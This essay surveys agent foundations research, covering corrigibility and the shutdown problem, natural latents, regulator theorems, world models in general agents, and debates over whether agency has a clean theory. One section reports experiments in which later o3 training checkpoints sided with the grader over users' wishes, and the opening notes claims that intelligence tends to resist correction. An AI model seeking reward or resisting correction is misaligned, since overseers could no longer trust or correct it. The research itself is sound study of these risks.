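Löb's theorem is a proven result, so it will remain a constraint on self-trust. Payor changed what an agent has to prove before it accepts a successor, and Demski changed the question so that the agent doesn't have to prove each action safe. In the shutdown problem, the indifference formula removed the simplest incentives to press or protect the button but created new ones. Among later proposals, Thornley's gave up complete preferences, Goldstein's dropped condition 3, and Harms's dropped condition 5, while Nayebi's assumed that successors inherit the right scores. The conflict between conditions 4 and 5 remains, and *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* still presents resistance to correction as a usual result of intelligence.

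The shutdown paper has had the wider influence. Thornley built on its theorems, Goldstein compared his own proposal with it, and Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, took its five conditions as his definition of corrigibility. None of them had to accept the rest of MIRI's programme. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* argues that the results follow directly from expected utility maximisation and require no unusual ideas about agents, which may help explain why other researchers used them.

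Work on self-trust has passed between researchers less reliably. Payor's lemma led to several more posts between 2023 and 2026, but mostly on one forum. A commenter there wrote that academics ought to be able to cite Critch's result and wondered how they would. Payor learned that someone had suggested the main idea of his 2025 tiling result 13 years earlier.

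## Testing foundational concepts on existing AI systems

The theorems about logical induction, self-trust and shutdown describe mathematical agents, and proving them did not require running an AI system. Altair defends this way of working in *Agent Foundations*, posted in August 2025. When people ask what experiments he plans, he feels as if they were asking why he hasn't soldered a prototype. He spends his time reading mathematics, pacing and trying to prove theorems, and has never thought he needed to run an experiment next.

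One of Altair's reasons is that the powerful agents he wants to understand do not exist, and building one to study it would be far too dangerous. He doesn't think present models show the phenomenon he cares about. He also thinks AI reverses the usual scientific problem, in which a scientist sees a phenomenon and looks for the laws behind it. People already know the laws that govern AI systems, such as the mathematics of computation and the learning algorithms, and want to know what will follow from them. Chemists needed a lot of data because everyday experience fits many theories of matter, but Altair believes decades of living among people have given him enough data about agents, and that he lacks only an understanding of it.

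He finds encouragement in cosmologists, who worked out the origin of the universe without being able to intervene in it, and in nuclear physicists, who got the first reactors and bombs mostly right on the first try. But both groups had data to work from, even without a full-scale trial. Cosmologists had telescopes, and Enrico Fermi's team took measurements on a series of smaller piles of uranium and graphite before building the first reactor in 1942.

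A long critical comment on the post argues that Altair does have something to experiment on, because humans and language models are both agents to some degree and language models are easy to test. If a theory of agency applies to neither, the critic sees no reason to expect it to fit the first powerful AI, which Soares himself has predicted will be a mess with no clearly separate goal inside it. The critic adds that we lack data on how far the models people want to align behave like agents at all, since even humans fit the description in some ways and not in others.

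Altair replied that by "experiments" he had meant things like running machine-learning code, not every kind of contact with reality. He constantly worries about whether his assumptions match the world, and he would look for ways to apply a theory once it made strong claims. After more than three years he did not have such a theory, and he would not be surprised to need a few more years. So he and the critic agree that a finished theory must be tested. The critic worries that in the years before then, a theorist on the wrong track may have no way to find out.

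Another reader compared the field to string theory, whose critics complain that it concerns energies nobody can reach. Altair answered that he wanted a general theory of agency that made testable predictions about current and near-future systems, and the reader asked to see some. One researcher offered his correct prediction that language models, with no extra training, would do reasonably well at predicting sequences drawn from Solomonoff's universal distribution, which gives higher probability to sequences that short programs can produce. He admitted that the link to theory was very loose, and someone who had never heard of Solomonoff might also have expected a good general pattern-finder to succeed.

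A more sympathetic reader thought the theory of agents might resemble the theory of computation, as Altair hopes, or the study of complex systems, where people often have to simulate and measure. In the reader's example, biologists first measured how an animal's energy use rises with its mass, which gave theorists something definite to explain. Geoffrey West and colleagues later derived the pattern from the networks that carry supplies around the body.

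### Concepts that two minds can share

Wentworth's work on natural abstraction is a good case for this dispute because it concerns concepts that people and AI models both seem to have. If an AI's internal concepts match human ones, people might be able to find the AI's version of "diamond" or "person" and use it to state a goal. But two minds can make identical predictions with quite different concepts, as the philosopher W. V. O. Quine pointed out. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) asked when one observer can be sure that a concept will translate into another observer's model, whatever concepts that model uses.

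They treat a concept as a *latent variable*, a quantity that a model uses to explain observations but that nobody observes directly. Let *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub> be observations of two parts of the world. A latent Λ is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

- *Mediation.* Once Λ is known, the observations are independent: *P(X<sub>1</sub>, X<sub>2</sub> | Λ) = P(X<sub>1</sub> | Λ) · P(X<sub>2</sub> | Λ)*. Λ accounts for everything that the two parts have in common.
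- *Redundancy.* Either observation is enough to work out Λ: *Λ = f<sub>1</sub>(X<sub>1</sub>) = f<sub>2</sub>(X<sub>2</sub>)*.

Suppose a factory fills each crate entirely with red balls or entirely with blue ones, and stamps every ball with a random digit. Alice models what she will see when she takes two balls from a crate, and her model includes the colour of the balls in that crate. This colour is a natural latent, because she can learn it from either ball, and once she knows it, seeing one ball doesn't help her predict the other. The digit on the first ball is not a natural latent, because she can't learn it from the second ball.

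Bob may use a different latent, such as a serial number that encodes the colour, the date and the foreman's name. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Bob's latent meets the mediation condition, it determines Alice's. To prove this for the example, let *p* be the probability that the crate is red given Bob's latent. By mediation, the two balls are independent given that latent, so the chance that the first is red and the second blue is *p*(1 − *p*). But balls from the same crate always match, so this chance is zero. Therefore *p* must be 0 or 1, which means Bob's latent determines the colour.

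Wentworth and Lorell also show that no condition weaker than redundancy would guarantee a translation. Bob could use a complete description of either ball as his latent, since anyone who knows everything about one ball has nothing left to learn about it from the other. To guarantee a translation, Alice's latent has to follow from each description alone, which is exactly what redundancy requires.

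Real concepts rarely meet the conditions perfectly, so the theorem allows for error. If mediation fails by *ε*<sub>med</sub> bits and redundancy by *ε*<sub>red</sub> bits, knowing Bob's latent leaves at most *ε*<sub>med</sub> + 2*ε*<sub>red</sub> bits of uncertainty about Alice's. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether heads or tails came up more often in each. The two majorities nearly always agree, with real doubt only when the coin is close to fair. On average, seeing one batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits, so the bound is loose but useful here.

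Whether a property is redundant depends heavily on the choice of observations. A single roll of a loaded die gives little information about how it is loaded, so the loading is not redundant across single rolls, but it is nearly redundant across two batches of 500. Similarly, any fair-sized portion of a gas in equilibrium reveals the temperature, and distant portions have almost nothing else in common.

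The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob already agree on how to divide the world into observations and on the probability of every combination of them. That is a lot to assume of a person and an AI that predicts much better than people do. Natural latents also don't exist for every set of observations, and nobody has shown that the concepts alignment most needs, such as human values, are natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn words from a handful of examples and that different neural networks often develop similar internal representations. These facts are good evidence that minds converge on concepts, but weaker evidence that natural latents are the reason.

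### Approximate cases and tests

A looser definition of a natural latent is easier to test for in data. *A visual guide to natural latents* explains the theory in terms of mutual information. In those terms, the looser definition replaces redundancy with the requirement that once either observation is known, the other has no mutual information with the latent. The crate's colour combined with an unrelated coin toss meets this requirement, although the result of the toss can't be inferred from any ball. Such a latent contains noise that will not translate, so researchers wanted to know whether a noise-free latent always exists nearby.

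In *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one also exists, with errors at most about nine times as large. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found an invalid step, and the post that accompanied the 2025 paper *Natural Latents* now has a note about the proof's failure. The theorem about translation did not depend on this proof, but the failure left open how widely the deterministic version applies.

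In August 2026 Lorell published a computer-checked proof of a similar statement for two observations, showing that the clean latent's total error is at most 1,771 times that of the loose one. Others reduced this factor to below 7 and proved that it must be above 2. Whether the result is useful in practice depends on this factor. If a loose latent has a total error of 0.01 bits, a factor of 1,771 limits the clean latent's error only to nearly 18 bits, which guarantees nothing for most concepts, while a factor of 7 limits it to 0.07 bits.

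Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation reaches similar results from a different starting point. It scores a whole model by how efficiently its latents are attached to the observations they influence. Suppose points on a page fall into four clusters, which form two groups. A good condensation has separate latents for the centre of each cluster, the centre of each group and the shape that all the clusters share. Researchers have since shown how to build an approximate condensation from a natural latent, and a slightly weaker kind of natural latent from a condensation. The two definitions have converged, though not fully independently, since Eisenstat's paper discusses Wentworth's theory.

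Researchers could test the theory on a neural network by finding an internal signal with any method that works and then checking whether it meets the two conditions. The few early attempts were rough. In one network that generates images, distant patches of a picture depended on the same small set of internal directions and were otherwise roughly independent, as the theory suggests. In a simple network that classifies handwritten digits, a few images that the network misclassified or barely got right obscured the expected effect. The researcher who ran these tests said they did not check predictions carefully derived from the theory, so neither result is strong evidence for or against it.

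Wentworth discourages the most obvious test of his theory, which is to apply it directly to large language models. He has said that anyone trying this is probably "very deeply confused" about natural abstractions, language and agency. He plans to work out the core of a theory of agency first and then apply it in practice. His advice rules out the systems on which outsiders could most easily check the theory, though he may be right that a signal inside a language model need not be a concept in his sense. A critic in the discussion of *Agent Foundations* noted that Wentworth had once tried and failed to build a product from his theory, and that he had earlier named theory running ahead of practice as a possible warning sign.

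### Working out what a system knows from what it achieves

Other theorems derive what information a system must have from what it achieves, without examining its internals. Earplugs, for example, reduce the noise the wearer hears without any information about that noise, whereas noise-cancelling headphones have to detect the noise to produce a sound wave that cancels it. Quiet alone therefore doesn't prove that a device is detecting noise, but a device must be doing so if it achieves more quiet than any device could without detecting the noise.

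Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd proved a precise version of this in 2004, and *Proof Explained*, a guide from December 2025, goes through the proof. Let *X* be the state of the environment, *A* the action that a system takes, and *Y* the state that results. Entropy, written *H*, measures uncertainty in bits, and the system's success is the entropy it removes, *H(X) − H(Y)*. Let *B* be the most entropy that any *blind* system, whose actions do not depend on *X*, could remove from any starting distribution. Then:

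*H(X) − H(Y) ≤ B + I(X; A)*

Here *I(X; A)* is the mutual information between the state and the action. For every bit that a system removes beyond the blind limit, its actions must carry at least one bit of information about the environment.

The proof treats each action separately. When a system takes action *a*, it behaves like a blind system that always takes *a*, except that it starts from a narrower range of states. On those occasions the entropy therefore falls by at most *B*. Averaging over actions gives *H(Y | A) ≥ H(X | A) − B*. Since *H(X | A) = H(X) − I(X; A)* by definition and *H(Y) ≥ H(Y | A)*, the bound follows.

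*Proof Explained* tests the bound on a guessing game. A computer picks a string of five binary digits. A player sees the first four and enters a guess that always ends in 1. A correct guess turns the string into 00000. A wrong guess leaves the string unchanged in one version of the game, while in a harsher version it replaces the string with a random one other than 00000.

| After a wrong guess | Starting strings | Entropy removed (bits) | Blind limit *B* | Information the bound guarantees | Information the player uses |
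|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| String unchanged | All 32 | 2.17 | 1 | 1.17 | 4 |
| String unchanged | The 16 that end in 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| String replaced | All 32 | 1.52 | 0 | 1.52 | 4 |
| String replaced | The 16 that end in 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The player uses the same four digits throughout, but an observer who sees only the strings before and after can often prove much less. The bound is tightest when a lack of information hurts the player's performance and the player fully uses the information it has.

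Information about the current state is also much less than a model of how the world works. A player who saw all five digits and entered the opposite of each would have five bits of information but never guess correctly. *Proof Explained* lists as open problems whether similar bounds hold for knowledge of an environment's dynamics, for environments where a system must remember earlier states, and for expected utility in place of entropy.

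Reducing entropy is a poor stand-in for pursuing a goal. Someone with an errand to run in uncertain weather can remove all uncertainty about the outcome by always staying at home. This requires no information about the weather, but the errand never gets done. It also makes the blind limit, the most entropy reduction possible without such information, so high that the bound can't be used to prove that a person who nearly always goes out suitably dressed has any information about the weather. A 2026 extension from Altair's Dovetail fellowship can be used to prove this, because it measures success by how close the results come to a chosen goal.

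*The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) defines an internal model without using probabilities. *K(W)* is the length of the shortest program that produces a description of the world *W*. A regulator *R* contains a model of *W* if knowing *R* makes that program shorter (*K(W | R) < K(W)*, ignoring small differences). The definition applies to a single object, but it is very permissive. A photograph of a room contains a model of the room in this sense, although it does not regulate anything.

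### General agents and world models

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a stronger result about dynamics. It shows that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals has, in a definite sense, learned how its environment works. This challenges the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that intelligent behaviour needs no internal model because the world is its own best model.

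They assume an environment with a finite number of states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and the transition probabilities never change. The agent sees the whole state, has at least two actions and doesn't act at random. Its goals are sequences of up to *n* steps, such as "reach this state, then take that action", or a choice between such sequences. For each goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance. They do not assume that the agent maximises expected utility or meets any other rationality condition.

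The proof extracts the environment's probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose an experimenter wants to know how often pulling a lever opens a door. The experimenter gives the agent a choice of two goals for 100 pulls: either the door opens at most *k* times, or it opens more than *k* times. The agent shows which goal it has chosen by its first action. A perfect agent picks whichever is more likely, so if it switches from one goal to the other at *k* = 30, the door opens about 30 per cent of the time. An imperfect agent's choices give a rougher answer. For an event with true probability *P*, the error is at most:

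*√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )*

If an event happens half the time and an agent achieves at least 90 per cent of the best possible success rate, the error in the agent's model is at most 10.5 percentage points with goals of 51 steps and at most 3.3 points with goals of 501 steps. Even an agent that achieves only 10 per cent of the best rate on goals of 501 steps must have a fairly accurate model, with an error of at most 10 points.

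The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If an event has a probability of 0.1 per cent, the 90 per cent agent's error at 501 steps can be up to 0.21 points, so its behaviour may be consistent with the event never happening. This matters for safety because the outcomes people most want an AI to predict may be rare. There is also no guarantee for agents that optimise only for the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind need not reveal anything useful about the probabilities, because picking the best action does not require an estimate of how likely that action is to work.

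They also tested a version of the method on trained agents in an environment whose probabilities they knew. For each agent, they measured the goal length *n* it could reach before its average shortfall exceeded 4 per cent. The error in the extracted model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, as the theorem suggests. The method still recovered accurate models from agents that badly failed some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. This is evidence that the result does not depend on near-perfect agents, but it doesn't show that anyone could apply the method to a language model on the open internet.

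*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and act partly at random, which brings the theorem closer to real systems.

Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy, the complete rule by which it chooses actions, contains enough information to reconstruct the environment. They do not prove that the agent consults a model when it decides, or that an interpretability researcher would find one in any particular part of a network. The theorem requires nothing more of a world model, so a giant table of the right action for every goal and situation would also count as having one. The proof also assumes the agent's goals are known. Earlier methods inferred a policy from a goal and a model, or a goal from a policy and a model, whereas this one infers a model from a policy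 and a goal. It therefore can't reveal an AI's hidden goals, and finding those is the harder problem for alignment.

An engineering team outside alignment has already used this foundational theorem without having to accept any wider theory of agency. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites it as a reason to train language models to predict how their environments will respond to their actions. The theorem gives only limited support for that. It implies that a sufficiently general agent already has such knowledge in some form, but does not show that training a model on prediction is a good way to make it general.

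### Does training make a model seek reward?

Turner and Demski's dispute about wireheading has led more directly to experiments. Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* objected to the common assumption that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding some of its behaviour, produces a system that wants reward. He described reward as strengthening whatever computation came just before it. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. While the robot does this, its network is probably processing rubbish and bins, so training strengthens that processing, and the robot may never come to care about the button.

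This argument cleared up a confusion between what a training process selects for and what the resulting system pursues, but it did not settle which goals training produces in practice. Ordinary behaviour rarely reveals those goals, because a model whose goal is to do a task well and one whose goal is a high score will usually act the same way when the grader rewards good work.

To distinguish models that seek reward from models that do what users or developers want, Højmark and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI taught models that the grader wanted one thing and that users or developers wanted another, then observed which side the models took (*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, July 2026). They tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a single training run, which included no safety training. Because the versions came from the same run,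 differences between them reflect how far training had gone and not a change of design. Later versions sided with the grader more often.

The result shows that reinforcement learning can push a capable model towards pleasing its grader. This is evidence against Turner's essay if it is read as confidently claiming that this would hardly ever happen, but it is compatible with his main point that reward does not *automatically* become the goal. The models may have learned a habit of doing whatever the grader seems to want without valuing reward for its own sake, and safety training might weaken the effect in released models. But researchers can now study how strong the tendency is and what changes it, instead of arguing about whether it would arise.

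*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) gives a mathematical framework for how traits spread during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, with computing power held fixed, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

Training a model in more environments may favor working out what the grader rewards over habits that help in only one environment. Suppose developers have enough computing power for 10,000 rewarded attempts, divided equally among the environments. With 10 environments, a habit that helps in only one can be strengthened at most 1,000 times. With 1,000 environments, the limit is 10. Working out what the grader rewards could be strengthened all 10,000 times in either case. Developers often vary training in the hope that a model will learn something general, but it may learn to aim for whatever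 the grader rewards as one of those general lessons.

Turner and Demski ended up disagreeing about what makes a network simple. The new framework focuses on how often training rewards a strategy, which people can count, rather than on how simple the strategy is. It predicts that models with more varied training will side with the grader more often. Researchers could test this by training copies of one model with the same computing power, some on few environments and others on many, and then giving them the contrasting beliefs that Højmark and colleagues used. If the copies with more varied training did not side with the grader more often, the framework would be wrong about at least that case.

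## Whether there is a clean theory of agency to find

Much of agent foundations assumes that agency has a compact theory, meaning a few concepts and laws that apply to very different agents, just as one definition of computation covers both long division and perfect chess. This is more ambitious than experimental work, where researchers can measure whether a model sides with its grader without first defining an agent. If agency is more like biology, with a few general principles and a vast number of separate mechanisms, researchers could search forever without finding such a theory. The five premises for putting foundations before engineering don't settle whether one exists, because the concept of a goal could be dangerously vague and still have no exact replacement.

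### Momentum or fitness

In September 2018, Richard Ngo gave the name "realism about rationality" to the assumption that a clean theory of agency exists. Issa Rice's wiki page *Something like realism about rationality* records his definition of a realist as someone who thinks reasoning and intelligence are more like momentum than like fitness. Momentum is mass times velocity, and physicists can prove things about it. Evolutionary fitness matters just as much in biology, but no biologist can calculate an animal's fitness from a short list of its traits, because fitness depends on the whole animal and everything around it.

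Ngo expected intelligence, like fitness, to have no formula, because human and animal minds are messy and so are neural networks. He admitted that human minds cope with many problems that evolution never prepared them for, which might suggest a general principle. But animals can also thrive in environments that are new to them, even though there is no formula for fitness. He was optimistic about using mathematics to describe the world in general, but less so about using it to describe thought.

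The contrast between momentum and fitness is less sharp than it looks, because biologists do have exact theorems about fitness. One is the Price equation. If offspring inherit a trait *z* exactly, and *w* is the number of offspring each animal has, the average of the trait changes in one generation by:

*Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄*

Suppose half the birds on an island have 12 mm beaks and three offspring each, and the other half have 10 mm beaks and one offspring each. The covariance between beak length and number of offspring is 1, and the average number of offspring is 2. Dividing the first by the second gives the increase in average beak length, 0.5 mm, from 11 mm to 11.5 mm. This holds whatever made long beaks useful. A quantity can therefore be too messy to calculate from an animal's traits and still follow an exact law.

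Vanessa Kosoy argued that fitness has a good definition, the expected number of descendants, and that only applying it to real organisms is messy. Ngo answered that intelligence could be defined just as easily, as expected performance on a wide range of tasks, but that this only lets us score minds and doesn't explain how they work. The Price equation supports Ngo's point, since someone has to count the offspring before using it.

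Another reader pointed out that engineers built machines that outfly birds without understanding most of how a bird works, and that a designed machine can be much simpler than an evolved one. This is a good reply for anyone who hopes to build an AI from a theory. It helps less with current AI systems, which developers train rather than design and which are more like the bird.

### Where the disagreement lies

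Demski didn't think Ngo's description fit him. He thought rationality was closer to fitness than to momentum, and that little depended on the answer. In his version of the analogy, MIRI is urging biologists to develop the theory of evolution, because animals have striking similarities that need explaining. Rohin Shah replied that someone who wants to know how antidepressants work should study their effects on animals.

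Other readers argued that the theory of evolution is useful for managing antibiotics, since it explains why overusing them breeds resistant bacteria. Shah found this only mildly persuasive. He thought a rough theory could support conclusions about things directly related to it, but not layers of further ideas built on those conclusions. A programmer, by contrast, can add two numbers without thinking about circuits because the layers underneath almost never fail. Shah counted at least two layers between MIRI's theories and a working AI system.

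Daniel Filan objected that unreliable parts can support a tower if people know how unreliable they are. For example, if three copies of a component fail independently and each gives the wrong answer 1 per cent of the time, a majority vote among them is wrong only about 0.03 per cent of the time. But if a theory wrongly assumes that every agent has fixed goals, all the conclusions that depend on that assumption can fail together.

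Issa Rice tried to locate the disagreement in *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux* (2020), the forerunner of the analysis that Rice and Manheim published two years later. On this analysis, if agency has no clean theory, people can't use one to build an AI from the ground up or to predict what any agent will do, so two of the three stronger cases for MIRI's research fail. The deconfusion case still holds, because even a rough theory might help people align AI. Demski was making that case, so Ngo's doubt does not refute him. It is a much bigger problem for Wentworth, whose argument about Goodhart's law seems to require exact concepts.

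Ngo said in a comment on Rice's post that he was very excited about deconfusion and rough theories of intelligence, but he didn't expect precise technical research to lead to them and wanted more cognitive science and less logic. Another commenter questioned how Rice separated exact theories from rough ones, arguing that the advantage of an exact theory is that people can tell how much accuracy they lose by simplifying it. Economists know that people are not perfectly rational, but they can begin to estimate how wrong the rational model is, which they can't yet do for the more realistic models from psychology. A clean theory may therefore be worth having even if it is false.

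In a 2025 comment on *Agent Foundations*, Ngo wrote that he had changed his position "dramatically" and now held something very close to what he used to call rationality realism. He thinks researchers should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he describes the principles of agency as "scale-free", so that evidence from economics, sociology and politics can improve technical work on alignment. His proposal treats an agent as a coalition of smaller agents, but he presented it as a rough sketch. His change of mind is interesting because he knew the objections so well, but it is weak evidence that a clean theory of agency exists, since he has not yet found one.

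In the same comment, Ngo endorsed a remark by another reader, Kaarel, that a rich field of "thinking-studies" already exists, including Turing on computation, Chomsky on syntax and Darwin on evolution. Kaarel expects this field to keep growing new branches of very different kinds, and thinks that asking what the "theory of agents" will look like assumes a wrong answer. So people can expect deep principles without expecting a single final theory.

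### Einstein, Neptune and the Moon

Ngo defended his new position in February 2026, when Wyeth published *We are confused about agency*. Wyeth is about 65 per cent confident that the phrase in his title is wrong. He believes that with enough study, one person could combine knowledge from existing fields to explain agency about as well as evolution and genetics explain life, or perhaps a little worse.

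Wyeth finds it hard to say what it would mean for people to be able to read what an AI knows, or for one system to reliably let another correct it. He wants researchers to name such confusions individually and work on the ones that matter for safety.

Ngo thought this was a bad model of scientific progress. In his view, researchers should look for the clearest failures of expected utility maximisation and treat them as clues to a better theory. He imagined physicists before Einstein claiming to be confused about space and time. Someone could have told them, much as Wyeth was telling his colleagues, that many equations containing those concepts already gave accurate predictions.

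Wyeth replied that expected utility theory works well for ideal agents, but that he sees no reason to expect an equally elegant theory for agents with limited computing power. He thought different theories might describe different aspects of these limited agents. He added that Einstein replaced one elegant theory with another, and that this is unusual outside physics. Ngo then accepted that his claim about scientific progress depended on there being a clean theory to find, and said he had not realised that this was their main disagreement.

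The history of astronomy shows why anomalies alone can't settle whether there is a clean theory of agency to find. In the 1840s, Uranus was not quite where Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier calculated that an unknown planet could be pulling it off course, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune almost exactly where he had predicted. Mercury's orbit had a similar anomaly, so in 1859 he proposed another unknown planet, Vulcan. Vulcan doesn't exist, and Mercury's orbit remained unexplained until Einstein replaced Newton's theory of gravity in 1915. Le Verrier had used the same method on both anomalies, and nothing in the data he had showed that one needed an extra planet and the other a new theory. The puzzle of the $5 and $10 bills could likewise point to a better theory of choice, or a few extra assumptions might be enough to fix it.

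An older example, from the discussion of Ngo's 2018 essay, is equally ambiguous. One reader imagined some early astronomers who insisted that planets must move in circles, and others who thought nature was too complicated for any simple rule. The first group was wrong about circles, but its successors discovered how planets move. Ngo, then still a sceptic, answered that planets were a favourable case, and that people studying what makes start-ups succeed would do better to experiment than to look for equations. Kepler needed both approaches. He was looking for a simple curve, but he gave up on circles because his best circular model of Mars's orbit disagreed with Tycho Brahe's measurements by 8 minutes of arc, about a quarter of the width of the full Moon.

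Wyeth preferred to compare AI safety to landing on the Moon, because both have a specific practical goal. A third participant accepted the comparison but thought the field had only got about as far as the Tsiolkovsky rocket equation, which gives how much a rocket can change its speed, based on its exhaust speed and the share of its mass that is fuel. This comparison is more optimistic than it sounds, because Tsiolkovsky could derive his equation in a few lines from Newton's laws, which were more than 200 years old when he published it in 1903. Yudkowsky's rocket story is set before anyone had discovered those laws. If Tsiolkovsky is the right comparison, the basic theory AI safety needs already exists, which is closer to Wyeth's position than to the third participant's.

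### Biology before Darwin

Wyeth's main analogy was between agency and life. Living things share some general principles, such as natural selection, and some machinery, such as DNA, and thermodynamics limits what any of them can do. Within those limits, they use many different mechanisms. Wyeth expects agents to follow a similar pattern.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen answered that having many useful concepts is little evidence against confusion, because biology had many before Darwin. Wyeth replied that biology before Darwin lacked even a partial answer to central questions such as where species come from. He thought it had no unifying principles for them until Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, whose theory was false but somewhat on the right track. On this view, only the period between Lamarck and Darwin might resemble the study of agency today, and Wyeth thought that period was short because the two were contemporaries.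 But Lamarck published his main account of evolution in 1809, the year Darwin was born, and Darwin published his 50 years later. Carl Linnaeus had begun classifying species in 1735, so biologists worked for more than a century with an impressive system of concepts and no good explanation of why it fitted so well.

Benson-Tilsen thinks biologists in 1900, decades after Darwin's work, were confused about fundamental things because they didn't know about gene regulatory networks, in which genes switch one another on and off. He suspects that biologists are confused about other fundamental things now. This makes his analogy hard to refute, because future discoveries can make any state of knowledge look confused. It would also weaken the slogan Wyeth was criticising. If people are confused about agency only in the way that biologists are still confused about life, they could do a great deal before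 resolving that confusion, just as doctors developed vaccines and antibiotics without a complete theory of life.

Some scientists before Darwin did know what they were missing. In 1836 the astronomer John Herschel called the replacement of extinct species by new ones the "mystery of mysteries", and Darwin quoted the phrase at the start of *On the Origin of Species*. This fits Ngo's advice to look for clues, but it also fits Wyeth's advice to name particular confusions, because Herschel was asking about the origin of species rather than describing a general confusion about life.

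Wyeth and Benson-Tilsen ended up closer to agreement than they began. They agreed that understanding agency as well as biologists understand life would not be enough for alignment. Wyeth also accepted that people are confused about *alignment*, but he thought it a mistake to study what a mind is in order to understand something narrower, such as trust. Benson-Tilsen replied that a mind able to rewrite itself might discard whatever part people were relying on, so people need to understand minds well enough to know which parts will last. If he is right, the narrower research also requires the general theory.

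### From unlimited to limited computing power

Ngo refined his original critique in discussions with Demski, and came to see it as mainly about theories that describe an ideal limit. AIXI and decision theory describe perfect reasoning, but Ngo doubted that anyone would have discovered evolution by asking what a perfectly fit animal would be like, or that "perfect fitness" even means anything. Demski answered that logical induction was an attempt to make the theory of rationality less idealised, by starting from reasoners who lack time to work everything out. He described his approach as trying to drag the ideal theory down to earth.

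There are good reasons to think the search for a clean theory of agency could fail. With unlimited computing power, trying every possibility solves almost any problem. With limited power, a good method has to exploit the structure of the particular problem. One example is multiplying two matrices, which are grids of numbers. The method taught in schools takes about *n*<sup>3</sup> multiplications for grids with *n* rows and columns. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a less obvious method that takes about *n*<sup>2.81</sup>. For *n* = 1,024 this reduces the number of multiplications from 1.07 billion to 282 million. Later methods have even lower exponents, but they are far more complicated and are slower at any size people would use. One of Ngo's readers concluded that algorithms don't get simpler as they get better, and thought the same might be true of intelligence.

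Kosoy replied that there could still be a clean theory *about* such methods. Either there is a best method that people can describe, or the methods get more complicated without end as they improve. Mathematicians might prove which is true, and either result would be informative. She compared this to cryptography, where theory shows what kinds of guarantee are possible but doesn't provide a finished product.

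Computer scientists have one clean theory of problem-solving with limited time. For problems whose answers are quick to check, Leonid Levin described a program that runs every possible program at once, giving each program of length *ℓ* a 2<sup>−ℓ</sup> share of the time, until one finds an answer. Apart from the time spent checking answers, it takes at most a fixed multiple of the best program's time. But if the best program is 1,000 bits long, that multiple is 2<sup>1000</sup>, or about 10<sup>301</sup>. Levin's method is general and in one sense optimal, yet it is useless in practice, and a clean theory of limited agents could be useless in the same way.

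In the *We are confused about agency* discussion, the participant who brought up Tsiolkovsky argued that a theory of limited agents should at least recover the theory of unlimited ones, *T*<sub>∞</sub>. If *T<sub>b</sub>* describes agents with computing power *b*, it should approach *T*<sub>∞</sub> as *b* grows. Physicists use this sort of test. For example, Einstein's formula for momentum, *mv*/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²), differs from Newton's *mv* by only about five parts in a billion at the Earth's orbital speed.

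Wyeth pointed out that this argument shows only that a clean theory of limited agents, if there is one, should have *some* theory of unlimited agents as its limit. It doesn't show that the clean theory exists. The other participant said he had never meant it as a proof, and that they disagreed because their prior expectations differed.

The test is also too easy to pass. Consider a chess program that looks *b* moves ahead and then scores the positions it reaches with a rough formula. Once *b* is large enough to reach the end of every game, the formula no longer matters and the program plays perfectly. This is true whether the formula adds or subtracts 9 points for having a queen. Both versions recover the theory of perfect chess, but with the few moves of foresight that real programs have, the second would favor moves that lose its queen. Logical induction has a similar weakness, because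 it guarantees good probabilities eventually but allows any probabilities on a given day.

Recovering the unlimited theory can therefore rule out some bad candidates, but it helps little in choosing among the rest. It may also distract from the most important problems. Wyeth noted that even an agent with a sound theoretical justification tends to become opaque as it runs. An ideal theory of what such an agent should believe would not give its makers a way to read its beliefs.

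### Whether agency is a natural kind

A more radical doubt is whether agency is the right thing to have a theory of. Philosophers call a category a natural kind if it reflects how the world is divided, rather than just what people find convenient. Gold is a standard example, because every gold atom has 79 protons. "Weed" is not one, since a weed is just a plant someone doesn't want. If agency is like "weed", a search for its essence will fail, even though the word is useful.

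People who hold this view worry that treating agency as a natural kind leads researchers to see expected utility maximisers as the real agents, and everything else as an imperfect version that will eventually become one. The usual argument that agents will become maximisers is that those that aren't can lose money for nothing. Suppose someone prefers being a good writer to being a mediocre one, but has no preference between either of these and being a lawyer. They might trade a good writing career for a legal one, and then the legal career for mediocre writing. They can avoid this without ranking law against writing if they never give up their current career for one that isn't strictly better. The argument therefore doesn't show that every sensible agent must become a utility maximiser. But that isn't evidence against other theories of agency, and several readers objected that utility maximisation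 was never central to the concept.

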